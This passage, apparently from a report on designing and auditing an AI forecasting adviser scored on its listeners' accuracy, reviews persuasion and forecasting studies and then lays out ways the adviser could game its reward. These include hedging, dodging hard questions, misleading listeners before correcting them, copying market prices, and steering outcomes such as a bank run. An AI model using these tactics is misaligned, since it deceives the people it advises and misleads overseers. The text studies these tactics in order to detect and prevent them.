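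How much people already know may matter too. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) tested AI agents that joined sports fans' discussions. The agents improved group forecasts on questions that offered a choice between two teams, but may not have helped on whether a figure would be over or under a stated line. Groups without AI did much worse on the second type of question than on the first, and the researchers suspect that people who are largely guessing can't make use of the help. In Schoenegger and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people with little idea of the answer seem to have gained most. Part of the reason for the difference may be that a rough figure can correct a wild guess about a quantity but hardly helps someone decide whether the true value is above or below a line.

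### A single share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and both groups forecast again. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked with colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

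The executives all forecast the same share price. ChatGPT made its users more optimistic, and the price turned out lower than optimists expected. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply, the same conversations could have made those users look more accurate, and the cautious discussions would have looked harmful. Adding another 3,000 executives would not have changed this. The rise in overconfidence is a more general warning, but measuring it properly would take many forecasts.

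Forecasts for other shares may have the same problem. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk by Clifton Green, a finance professor at Emory University, about research on language models' stock forecasts. The forecasts were too optimistic and projected past returns into the future, and changing the models' instructions reduced the second bias only modestly. A proper test would cover many companies and many dates, because shares tend to rise and fall together, and a hundred companies on one afternoon amount to far fewer than a hundred independent questions.

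Parra-Moyano et al.'s comparison with peer discussion is still useful because many listeners would turn to colleagues if they didn't have the adviser. Even if people do better with the adviser than by thinking alone, they may end up worse off if it replaces those conversations.

### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

An adviser trained on p1 should be persuasive when it is right and should not push people towards wrong answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested a model that argued for both right and wrong answers. In their first experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasting. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right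 or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy above the level people reached alone, and its deceptive arguments lowered it below that level.

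Each question had only two answers, so anyone who resisted a deceptive persuader was right. People's accuracy with Claude was therefore 88.6% when it was truthful and 54.3% when it was deceptive. Over an even mix of truthful and deceptive advice, accuracy averaged about 71% with Claude, the more persuasive adviser, and about 75% with human persuaders.

Claude's influence declined over the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. A developer should therefore test an adviser over many questions with the same people, as a single conversation may not show how much they will listen later. Liu, Salvi and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their design would come close to testing the scheme directly if people gave probabilities instead and the adviser were free to argue for whatever it believes.

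*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found a similar symmetry. Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People also rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, and it increased their trust in AI more. Listeners' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for outcomes when testing an adviser.

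### How well AI forecasts on its own

The adviser can share only the information it has, so its own accuracy largely determines how much it can help. In 2024, according to the ForecastBench results that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite, the best model had a loss of 0.136 without access to the crowd's forecast, worse than the general public's 0.121. Results from 2025 differed on how far models had caught up. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) contrasts research that put models at or near human level with a public Metaculus tournament that expert forecasters still won by a significant margin.

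Some of the disagreement is about how to summarize the losses. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier loss of 0.0225 for the experts, their median over 157 questions, far better than the 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3. The experts' mean loss was 0.1573. A forecaster who is fairly confident and right on more than half of the questions will have a low median loss, however badly she does on the rest. If o3's figure is a mean, as Brier losses normally are, o3 did slightly better than the experts.

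In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that their AI system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, made the same claim for several systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, gathers recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

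The statistical evidence that these systems match superforecasters is that tests found no significant difference in accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems, a method it says becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

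Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also argues that many of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases and don't resemble the novel situations its clients ask about.

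Good Judgment also cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If the newer systems likewise do little more than repeat prices, the people they advise could get the same help by looking up the price.

Good Judgment's own example is weaker. It describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters have beaten the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters said 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was for a time below 90%. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, and forecasting 100% instead of 92% lowers the Brier loss by just 0.006 if the cut happens and raises it by 0.15 if it doesn't.

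The dispute over superforecasters has limited relevance to the scoring scheme because most listeners aren't superforecasters. In Ming's pilot, people without AI had a loss of 14.7, while even the weakest model, a small one from Meta, had a loss of 7.1. A good adviser is likely to be more accurate than most of the people it talks to on most questions that resolve soon.

### What the listener adds

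In that case, if forecasts were the only goal, the developer could publish the adviser's numbers and the scheme would not need a listener. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where for about a decade a person could still improve on a computer's play by working with it, until computers became much stronger than people. They expect the benefit of combining people with AI to disappear in the same way if AI comes to outperform people at most of the skills that forecasting needs.

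A less accurate listener can still improve the adviser's forecast if her errors differ enough from the adviser's. Let A be the adviser's mean Brier loss and H the listener's. Let r be the average product of their errors divided by √(AH), which measures how closely the errors coincide. Moving the adviser's forecast a small fraction w of the way towards the listener's changes its mean loss by about 2w(r√(AH) − A), so the loss falls only if r is below √(A/H). Ming's averages are 5.5 for the models and 14.7 for people, so r would have to be below 0.61.

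That is hard to achieve on yes/no questions, because everyone's errors point the same way. If the event happens, for example, no forecast was too high. Suppose the adviser's loss is 0.10, the listener's is 0.15, and r is 0.7. The best combination lies only 18% of the way from the adviser's forecast to the listener's, and it lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.097.

Byun and Wilder found even less to gain in practice. On ForecastBench, the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5's was 0.963. Statistically correcting the people's forecasts gave a loss of 0.154. Then adding GPT-5's forecast, with a cautious rule meant for someone unsure how good the AI is, did not change the loss. The most successful of several instructions to the model, to argue against the usual view, lowered the loss to 0.153. The people's uncorrected loss was 0.514, which is unusual for this benchmark and far worse than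 saying 50% every time, so the absolute figures need some caution.

These calculations cover forecasts about public events, where the adviser and the listener read much the same news. A listener can contribute far more when she knows something the adviser doesn't. Suppose the adviser believes the bill has an 80% chance of passing this year. The listener works for the committee and has heard that the chairman will postpone the vote until January, so the right figure is 10%. If the adviser talks her into 80%, its expected loss is 0.58. If it asks what she knows and revises its forecast to 10%, the expected loss is 0.09.

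A reward based on p1 therefore gives the adviser a good reason to ask questions, as would a reward for its own forecast if it could revise that forecast after the conversation. But the adviser won't learn to ask if its simulated listeners never know anything useful, so the developer should give some of them private facts during training. The test on people should do the same, for example by having a randomly chosen half of the listeners read a true and relevant note that the adviser can't see. If these listeners end up no more accurate than the other half, the adviser either never found out what they knew or talked them out of it.

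## Detecting and preventing gaming of the score

An adviser can raise its reward without leaving people better informed, even if nobody intends it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes how faulty incentives affect human forecasters. Some exploit them on purpose, some rise in the rankings because they happen to forecast in the rewarded way, and some treat their scores as feedback and gradually adjust. Training an adviser resembles the last case, because it makes any behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, including behaviour the developer would have rejected.

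### Hedging

If an adviser believes a bill has a 90% chance of passing but speaks so cautiously that the listener ends at 70%, the adviser's expected Brier loss rises by (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04. A strictly proper score therefore discourages hedging, but hedging can still benefit the adviser if the developer uses a score that isn't strictly proper or if listeners interpret the same words differently.

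A score that rewards only calibration is the simplest to game, since an adviser can do well by telling everyone the base rate. Extra penalties for confident errors can also be gamed. Suppose the developer adds a penalty whenever a listener ends above 80% and the event doesn't happen. An adviser that believes the probability is 90% and brings the listener to 90% expects to incur the penalty 10% of the time. Leaving her at exactly 80% avoids the penalty and adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, so hedging is worthwhile if the penalty is above 0.1. A cluster of answers at or just below 80% would reveal this hedging. The developer should drop the penalty and, if confident errors matter that much, use the log score, though it gives more weight to careless answers of 0% and 100%.

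Hedging can also improve an adviser's score under a proper scoring rule when people interpret a strong message very differently. Suppose the adviser believes 90%, and "almost certain" moves half of all listeners to 100% and the other half to 60%. Their squared distances from 90% are 0.01 and 0.09, so the wording adds 0.05 to the adviser's penalty on average. Saying "likely", which brings everyone to 75%, adds only 0.0225. This hedge makes listeners more accurate on average, so it is hardly cheating, but they still don't learn what the adviser believes. The developer can detect it by checking whether answers vary more after strong messages than after mild ones. Stating a number and asking the listener what she understood by it should reduce the variation, though the conversation will take longer.

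A listener may also end at 70% because the adviser was unsure. To check this, the developer can give a separate copy of the model the same evidence, score it only on its own forecast, and compare that forecast with p1. Suppose listeners ended at 70% on a hundred questions. The copy forecast 90% on fifty of them and 50% on the other fifty, and the events happened at those rates. The listeners are perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 events happened, but their mean loss is 0.21. It would have been 0.17 if they had adopted the copy's forecasts, so the adviser had useful information that did not reach them. If the copy had also forecast 70% every time, that would have shown that the adviser was unsure.

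The gap of 0.04 reaches twice its standard error after about 70 independent questions. Someone must also read the messages, because a stubborn listener can stay at 70% even after the adviser tells her 90%. The main added work is a second forecast for every conversation in the check.

### Easy questions

An adviser that brings a listener to exactly the right probability still has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q). That is about 0.02 when q is 0.02, but 0.25 when q is 0.5. Suppose two advisers always bring people to the right probability but discuss different questions:

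| | Conversations with q = 0.02 | Conversations with q = 0.5 | Mean expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 80 | 20 | 0.066 |
| Adviser B | 20 | 80 | 0.204 |

The advisers are equally skilled, but B's loss is three times as high. Even an adviser that left every listener's probability twenty percentage points too high would have a loss of just 0.06 if it discussed only the easy questions.

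Sempere and Lawsen show how strong the incentive is to avoid hard questions. To protect her average, a forecaster with an average loss of 0.16 should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the probability exactly. Her expected loss on such an event would be more than 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.16. Any forecast between 40% and 60% will make her average worse whatever happens, because the loss will be more than 0.4², which is also 0.16. An adviser rewarded on its average could avoid hard questions by changing the subject or ending difficult conversations early.

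People's choice of questions seems to be related to their forecasting skill. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that good forecasters tend to choose more questions than bad ones. Using these choices as well as the forecasts could improve their statistical model's estimates of ability. The people they studied had volunteered for tournaments, so the result may not carry over to advisers, but it is a reason to record which questions an adviser declines as well as how it does on the rest.

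ForecastBench met the problem when it compared forecasters who had answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe its solution, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted loss = Brier loss − γ + average γ,

where γ is the question's estimated difficulty. For questions from prediction markets, γ is the market price's own Brier loss. For the others, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. If the market also had the right probabilities in the example above, the adjustment would remove the whole difference between A and B. Where there is no market, a developer can use other people's forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026)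 subtracts the loss of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts, each from a different person.

Subtracting γ keeps the score proper if the adviser can't influence γ, but dividing by a measure of difficulty generally makes it improper. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a common adjustment that subtracts the average loss on a question and then divides by the spread of losses. This adjustment is useful for ranking forecasters afterwards but unsuitable as a reward.

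*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's scoring, cites simulations by the benchmark's organisers in which the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier score. On real forecasts, however, Dominus found that when the market's loss rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. Forecasters therefore compare better with the market on questions where its loss is high, and an adviser could still gain by seeking out those questions. The effect was much smaller among the strongest forecasters.

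A developer may also want to report results separately for easy and hard questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts questions by how uncertain the combined forecast was, never by the outcome. Sorting by forecasters' losses would be misleading, because losses depend on the outcome. Suppose a hundred events each have a 90% chance and ten of them fail to happen. Those ten would look "hard" because good forecasters had large losses on them. Someone who always said 60% would have a loss of 0.36 on each, against 0.81 for someone who correctly said 90%.

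Even when everyone answers the same questions, the average Brier loss rewards some skills more than others. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty questions with a 50% base rate and fifty about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions has an average loss of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the loss on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, with an average of about 0.10. A developer who cares most about disasters should report the loss on those questions separately.

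The improvement reward still gives the adviser an incentive to choose questions, but it now favours obscure subjects with obvious answers. If the listener has never heard of a subject and says 50%, moving her to the correct 2% gives a reward of 0.23. Moving someone from 30% to 50% on a hard question gives only 0.04. If a control group with a search engine also reaches 2%, the adviser mostly just saved the listener a search, and using the control group's loss as the baseline removes that part of the gain.

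The best protection is to have someone else choose the questions and have the adviser take all of them. Sempere and Lawsen suggest either requiring a forecast on every question or using the crowd's median wherever a forecaster gives none. Similarly, if an adviser declines a conversation, the developer can score it as if the listener had kept her first answer. The drawback of taking every question is that some conversations will be about subjects on which the adviser has little to offer.

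### Moving the starting point

Suppose a listener gives the bill a 60% chance, and the adviser correctly believes 80%. If the adviser honestly brings her to 80%, its reward is the improvement in her score, which is expected to be (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. But if the adviser first lowers her to 20% before scoring begins, the developer records 20% as p0. The adviser then brings her up to 80%, and its expected reward is (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.36. This is nine times the reward for the honest conversation, even though she ends with the same belief.

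Scoring every change removes the profit, because the first chat then scores −0.32 and the total returns to 0.04. This requires the developer to ask for her probability before her first contact with the adviser and to score every change after that.

An adviser could mislead a listener in one conversation, then earn credit for correcting them in a later one. It is unlikely to learn this if training rewards each conversation separately and gives the earlier one no credit for the later one. The danger is greater if the adviser remembers people between conversations and is trained on its total reward over months. The developer can check for this by comparing the probabilities that new and returning listeners give before a conversation. If new listeners start at 60% on a question and returning listeners start at 20%, and they haven't read different news, the earlier conversations need investigation.

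Bluffing in a prediction market is similar. A trader who thinks an event is likely sells to push the price down, waits for others to follow, and then buys cheaply. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, she expects to lose money when she moves the price away from her belief, so bluffing earns her nothing extra if nobody else reacts. Suppose she believes the probability is 80% and moves the price from 60% to 20%, for an expected loss of 0.32. If other traders think she knows something and push the price down to 10%, she can expect to earn 0.49 by moving it back to 80%. Her total expected profit is then 0.17, compared with 0.04 for trading honestly from the start.

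False information can have the same effect as a false trade. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll from a firm called Delphi Analytica that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On PredictIt, a betting market, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then ended the day at 70. A trader who sold at 78 and bought back at 63 would have made 15 cents per contract. The people behind the poll may have wanted attention more than money, and the firm denied trying to move the market.

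An adviser's listeners can spread its claims much as those traders spread the poll. Suppose the woman whose estimate the adviser lowered to 20% repeats its argument to a colleague, who also drops from 60% to 20%. The adviser later corrects them both. It gains 0.04 from the woman, because the developer scored both changes in her estimate, but 0.36 from her colleague, whose first change nobody recorded. Its total is 0.40, whereas honest advice to both would have earned 0.08.

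A control group with no direct or indirect contact with the adviser solves this, because its members would still say 60%. The developer could keep the two groups separate by assigning whole offices or towns, rather than individuals, to the adviser or the control group. This needs a larger trial and becomes impractical once most people use the adviser.

The adviser could also weaken a public baseline. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster can make herself look better by opening puppet accounts that give bad forecasts on the questions she answers. If the baseline is a crowd forecast and many of the adviser's listeners belong to that crowd, the adviser can get the same effect by misleading them. A baseline forecast that the developer stores before the adviser speaks to anyone is safer, but it goes out of date and makes the reward noisier.

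### Copying the market price

An adviser can earn most of the available reward by quoting a price. In the earlier example, the listener starts at 40%, the price is 60% and the right figure is 70%. If she accepts the price, quoting it improves her expected score by 0.08, compared with 0.09 for the best possible advice. If quoting takes one minute and research takes five, an adviser earns 4.8 from an hour of quoting and 1.08 from an hour of research.

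A proper scoring rule gives people who forecast a reason to report their honest probability, but not necessarily a reason to research it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a complaint about Metaculus, whose rule was proper but gave points on many questions even for a bad forecast. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could earn more points than someone who spent an hour on one. People who did no research did best by copying the crowd's forecast. Metaculus's founder replied that the site benefits from having many predictions. Sempere and Lawsen add that copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, because people who copy it seldom come back to update their forecasts.

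They also prove that a forecaster can gain by copying when her loss is compared with the *average loss* of the others. Suppose two people say 40% and 80%, and a third knows nothing and enters their average, 60%. If the event happens, her loss is 0.16 and their average loss is 0.20. If it doesn't, her loss is 0.36 and their average loss is 0.40, so hers is 0.04 lower either way. A developer who uses the control group's average loss as a baseline should therefore keep the group's answers from the adviser until the conversation is over.

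Language models do copy market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 repeated the exact price it had been shown on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. The prices were about ten days old, so GPT-4.5 would have done better by looking up the current ones.

In August 2026, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would have scored on ForecastBench by copying the displayed market price. The benchmark reports a Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.93. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts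 were due. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

As Dominus notes, a close match with the market price doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster and a good market will often agree. A more informative test is to run matched conversations, letting the adviser see the price in only half of them. If nearly all of the listeners' improvement disappears without the price, the adviser was adding little.

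One way to discourage copying the market price is to score forecasts relative to it, so that copying scores zero, but real gains over a market are small and take hundreds of questions to detect. Another is to include questions that have no market. Using the market price as a provisional outcome makes copying more rewarding. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast, which made copying that forecast the ideal strategy until the questions resolved.

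### Changing the outcome

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an explicit 1956 statement of this assumption. The assumption often fails for an adviser, whose listeners may vote on bills, manage banks or trade shares.

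An adviser's lowest possible expected loss is q(1 − q), where q is the event's probability, so the adviser gains when events become more predictable. Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing, and the listener chairs the committee considering it. Honest advice leaves her forecast at 50%, with an expected loss of 0.25. If the adviser persuades her to abandon the bill, its chance of passing and her forecast both fall to 5%, and the expected loss falls to about 0.05. Rewarding improvement over her first forecast doesn't remove this incentive, because a forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the bill passes. The adviser still earns about 0.20 for getting the bill dropped.

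Even a bare forecast can change the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula they chose for the readers' reaction, three forecasts would turn out to be accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. The formula also gives the chance of a run after a forecast of 100%:

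| Published forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

An AI rewarded for a low Brier loss does best by announcing that a bank run is certain, because the announcement itself makes a run very likely. The score does not penalize the AI for ruining the bank.

A small influence on the event is enough to distort a forecast. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening if the published forecast is 80%, and every ten points added to the forecast raise that chance by two points. The honest forecast of 80% has an expected loss of 0.160. A forecast of 90% raises the true chance to 82% and has an expected loss of 0.154, so the forecaster gains by overstating the chance.

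Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate because the forecast influences the outcome. For yes/no questions, a developer who knows the limit of the adviser's influence can design a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But the closer it is, the more unevenly the rule penalizes errors. For example, a mistake near 67% may be penalized far more than the same mistake near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring probabilities were on average 0.10 away from the true ones. The error can therefore be substantial, but these were random toy cases, so they don't show how large it would be for an adviser. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already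 found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in a yes/no model, and proposed a simple class of alternative rules. The model also allows for audits.

Oesterheld and colleagues recommend changing the training instead, so that each update treats the current probabilities of the outcomes as fixed and adjusts only the forecast to fit them. The forecasts then become accurate without favouring predictable events. With replayed questions, the outcomes are already fixed, because nothing the adviser tells a simulated listener in training can change a past event. An accurate forecast can still do harm. For example, the 90% forecast of a bank run is accurate, and the training might settle on it by chance.

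For live questions, the developer can leave out of the reward any event that the listener might influence, but this excludes many of the decisions people most need advice on. To detect influence, the developer can randomly choose which of a set of similar events the adviser may discuss with the people involved, then compare how often the events happen in the two groups. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 380 events in each group, so this check is practical only for common events such as late deliveries or missed payments.

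### Questions that nobody scores

The listener may need to know whether the bill will pass, whether it covers her firm, and what it would cost. If the developer scores only her forecast of the vote, the adviser gets the same score whether or not it mentions that firms as small as hers are exempt. It therefore does best to spend the whole ten minutes on the vote.

People competing on forecasting sites have a stronger reason to leave out useful information, since sharing it helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus's top ten forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and one on only 0.7%. Another top forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. The organisers of one tournament with a $50,000 prize began to require at least three comments from each participant. A developer who ranks several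 advisers against each other would create the same incentive. Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding a group for the accuracy of its combined forecast, but this makes it harder to tell who contributed.

The developer can detect whether the adviser is neglecting related questions by asking listeners some that the adviser did not know would count toward the score. Suppose the listeners' expected loss falls by 0.09 on the announced question but only 0.01 on the related ones. The related questions may be harder, but if a person with the same sources can reduce listeners' expected loss on them by 0.06, the adviser is probably neglecting them.

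A better arrangement is to choose the scored question only after the conversation. If the developer draws one of twenty questions at random, the adviser's expected reward is its average improvement across all twenty, so it gains by covering the subject broadly. Band and colleagues similarly hid the reader's question from the model that wrote the passage. Asking for p0 on all twenty questions would be tedious and might reveal the list, so a control group is a more practical baseline. Random choice also makes the reward noisier, and it can't help with facts relevant to none of the twenty questions.

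### Early answers and lucky winners

Some questions can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. If the developer updates the adviser as outcomes arrive, most of the early outcomes for such questions will be "yes", and training will lead the adviser to push its listeners' probabilities too high.

Sempere and Lawsen found a related flaw in the scoring used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The score averaged a forecaster's daily losses over the time the question was actually open, so a forecast for the first two weeks counted fully if the question resolved then, but hardly at all if it stayed open for a year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a prime minister resigns within two weeks, and otherwise he stays all year. A forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks, rather than 10%, and 0% afterwards. Good Judgment told them it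 had known of the problem since an earlier government tournament, where the other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that its superforecasters' platform used a proper rule. The solution is to weight forecasts by the time a question was *scheduled* to stay open. An adviser's developer should likewise group questions by deadline and wait for the whole group to resolve before scoring any of them, even if some answers arrive months earlier.

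Choosing the best of many trained advisers also turns the test into a tournament, which can reward dishonest answers. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions about quantities. Honest answers put her in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two answers raised this to 17.3%. In simulations with ten yes/no questions, the most successful strategy was to change the answer closest to 50% to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled honest forecasters reached the top five less often. A developer who trains thirty versions of the adviser and keeps the one with the best score on a few questions is therefore likely to pick an overconfident one. Using more questions reduces the problem, and testing the winner on new questions shows how much of its lead was luck.

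### An audit checklist

The person who runs the audit should not depend on the adviser's score for pay or promotion. The audit questions must also stay out of training, and if the developer retrains the adviser after a failed audit, the next audit must use new questions. A control group and questions set by someone else should come first, because together they expose inflated starting points and convenient choices of subject.

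| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Questions set by others | Have an outside group write the questions and fix the sources and deadlines before any conversation | The adviser does much better on the developer's questions than on the outsiders', after adjustment for difficulty |
| Full coverage | Count every assigned conversation, including those the adviser declined or cut short | It finishes nearly all conversations about near-certain events but far fewer about even chances |
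| Held-out related questions | Ask listeners about matters the adviser did not know would count | They improve only on the announced question |
| Control group | Randomly assign people, or whole offices, to have no contact with the adviser | Unadvised people improve as much, or returning listeners start further from the truth than the control group |
| Separate forecast | Ask a copy of the model, scored on its own accuracy, for a forecast from the same evidence | Its forecasts predict outcomes that the listeners' answers miss |
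| Hidden prices | Withhold market prices and crowd forecasts in a random half of conversations | Most of the listeners' gain disappears |
| Outcome comparison | Randomly choose which similar events the adviser may discuss with the people involved | The discussed events happen more or less often than the others |
| Complete deadlines | Score questions only when every question in the group has reached its deadline | Results were better when the developer counted only the early answers |
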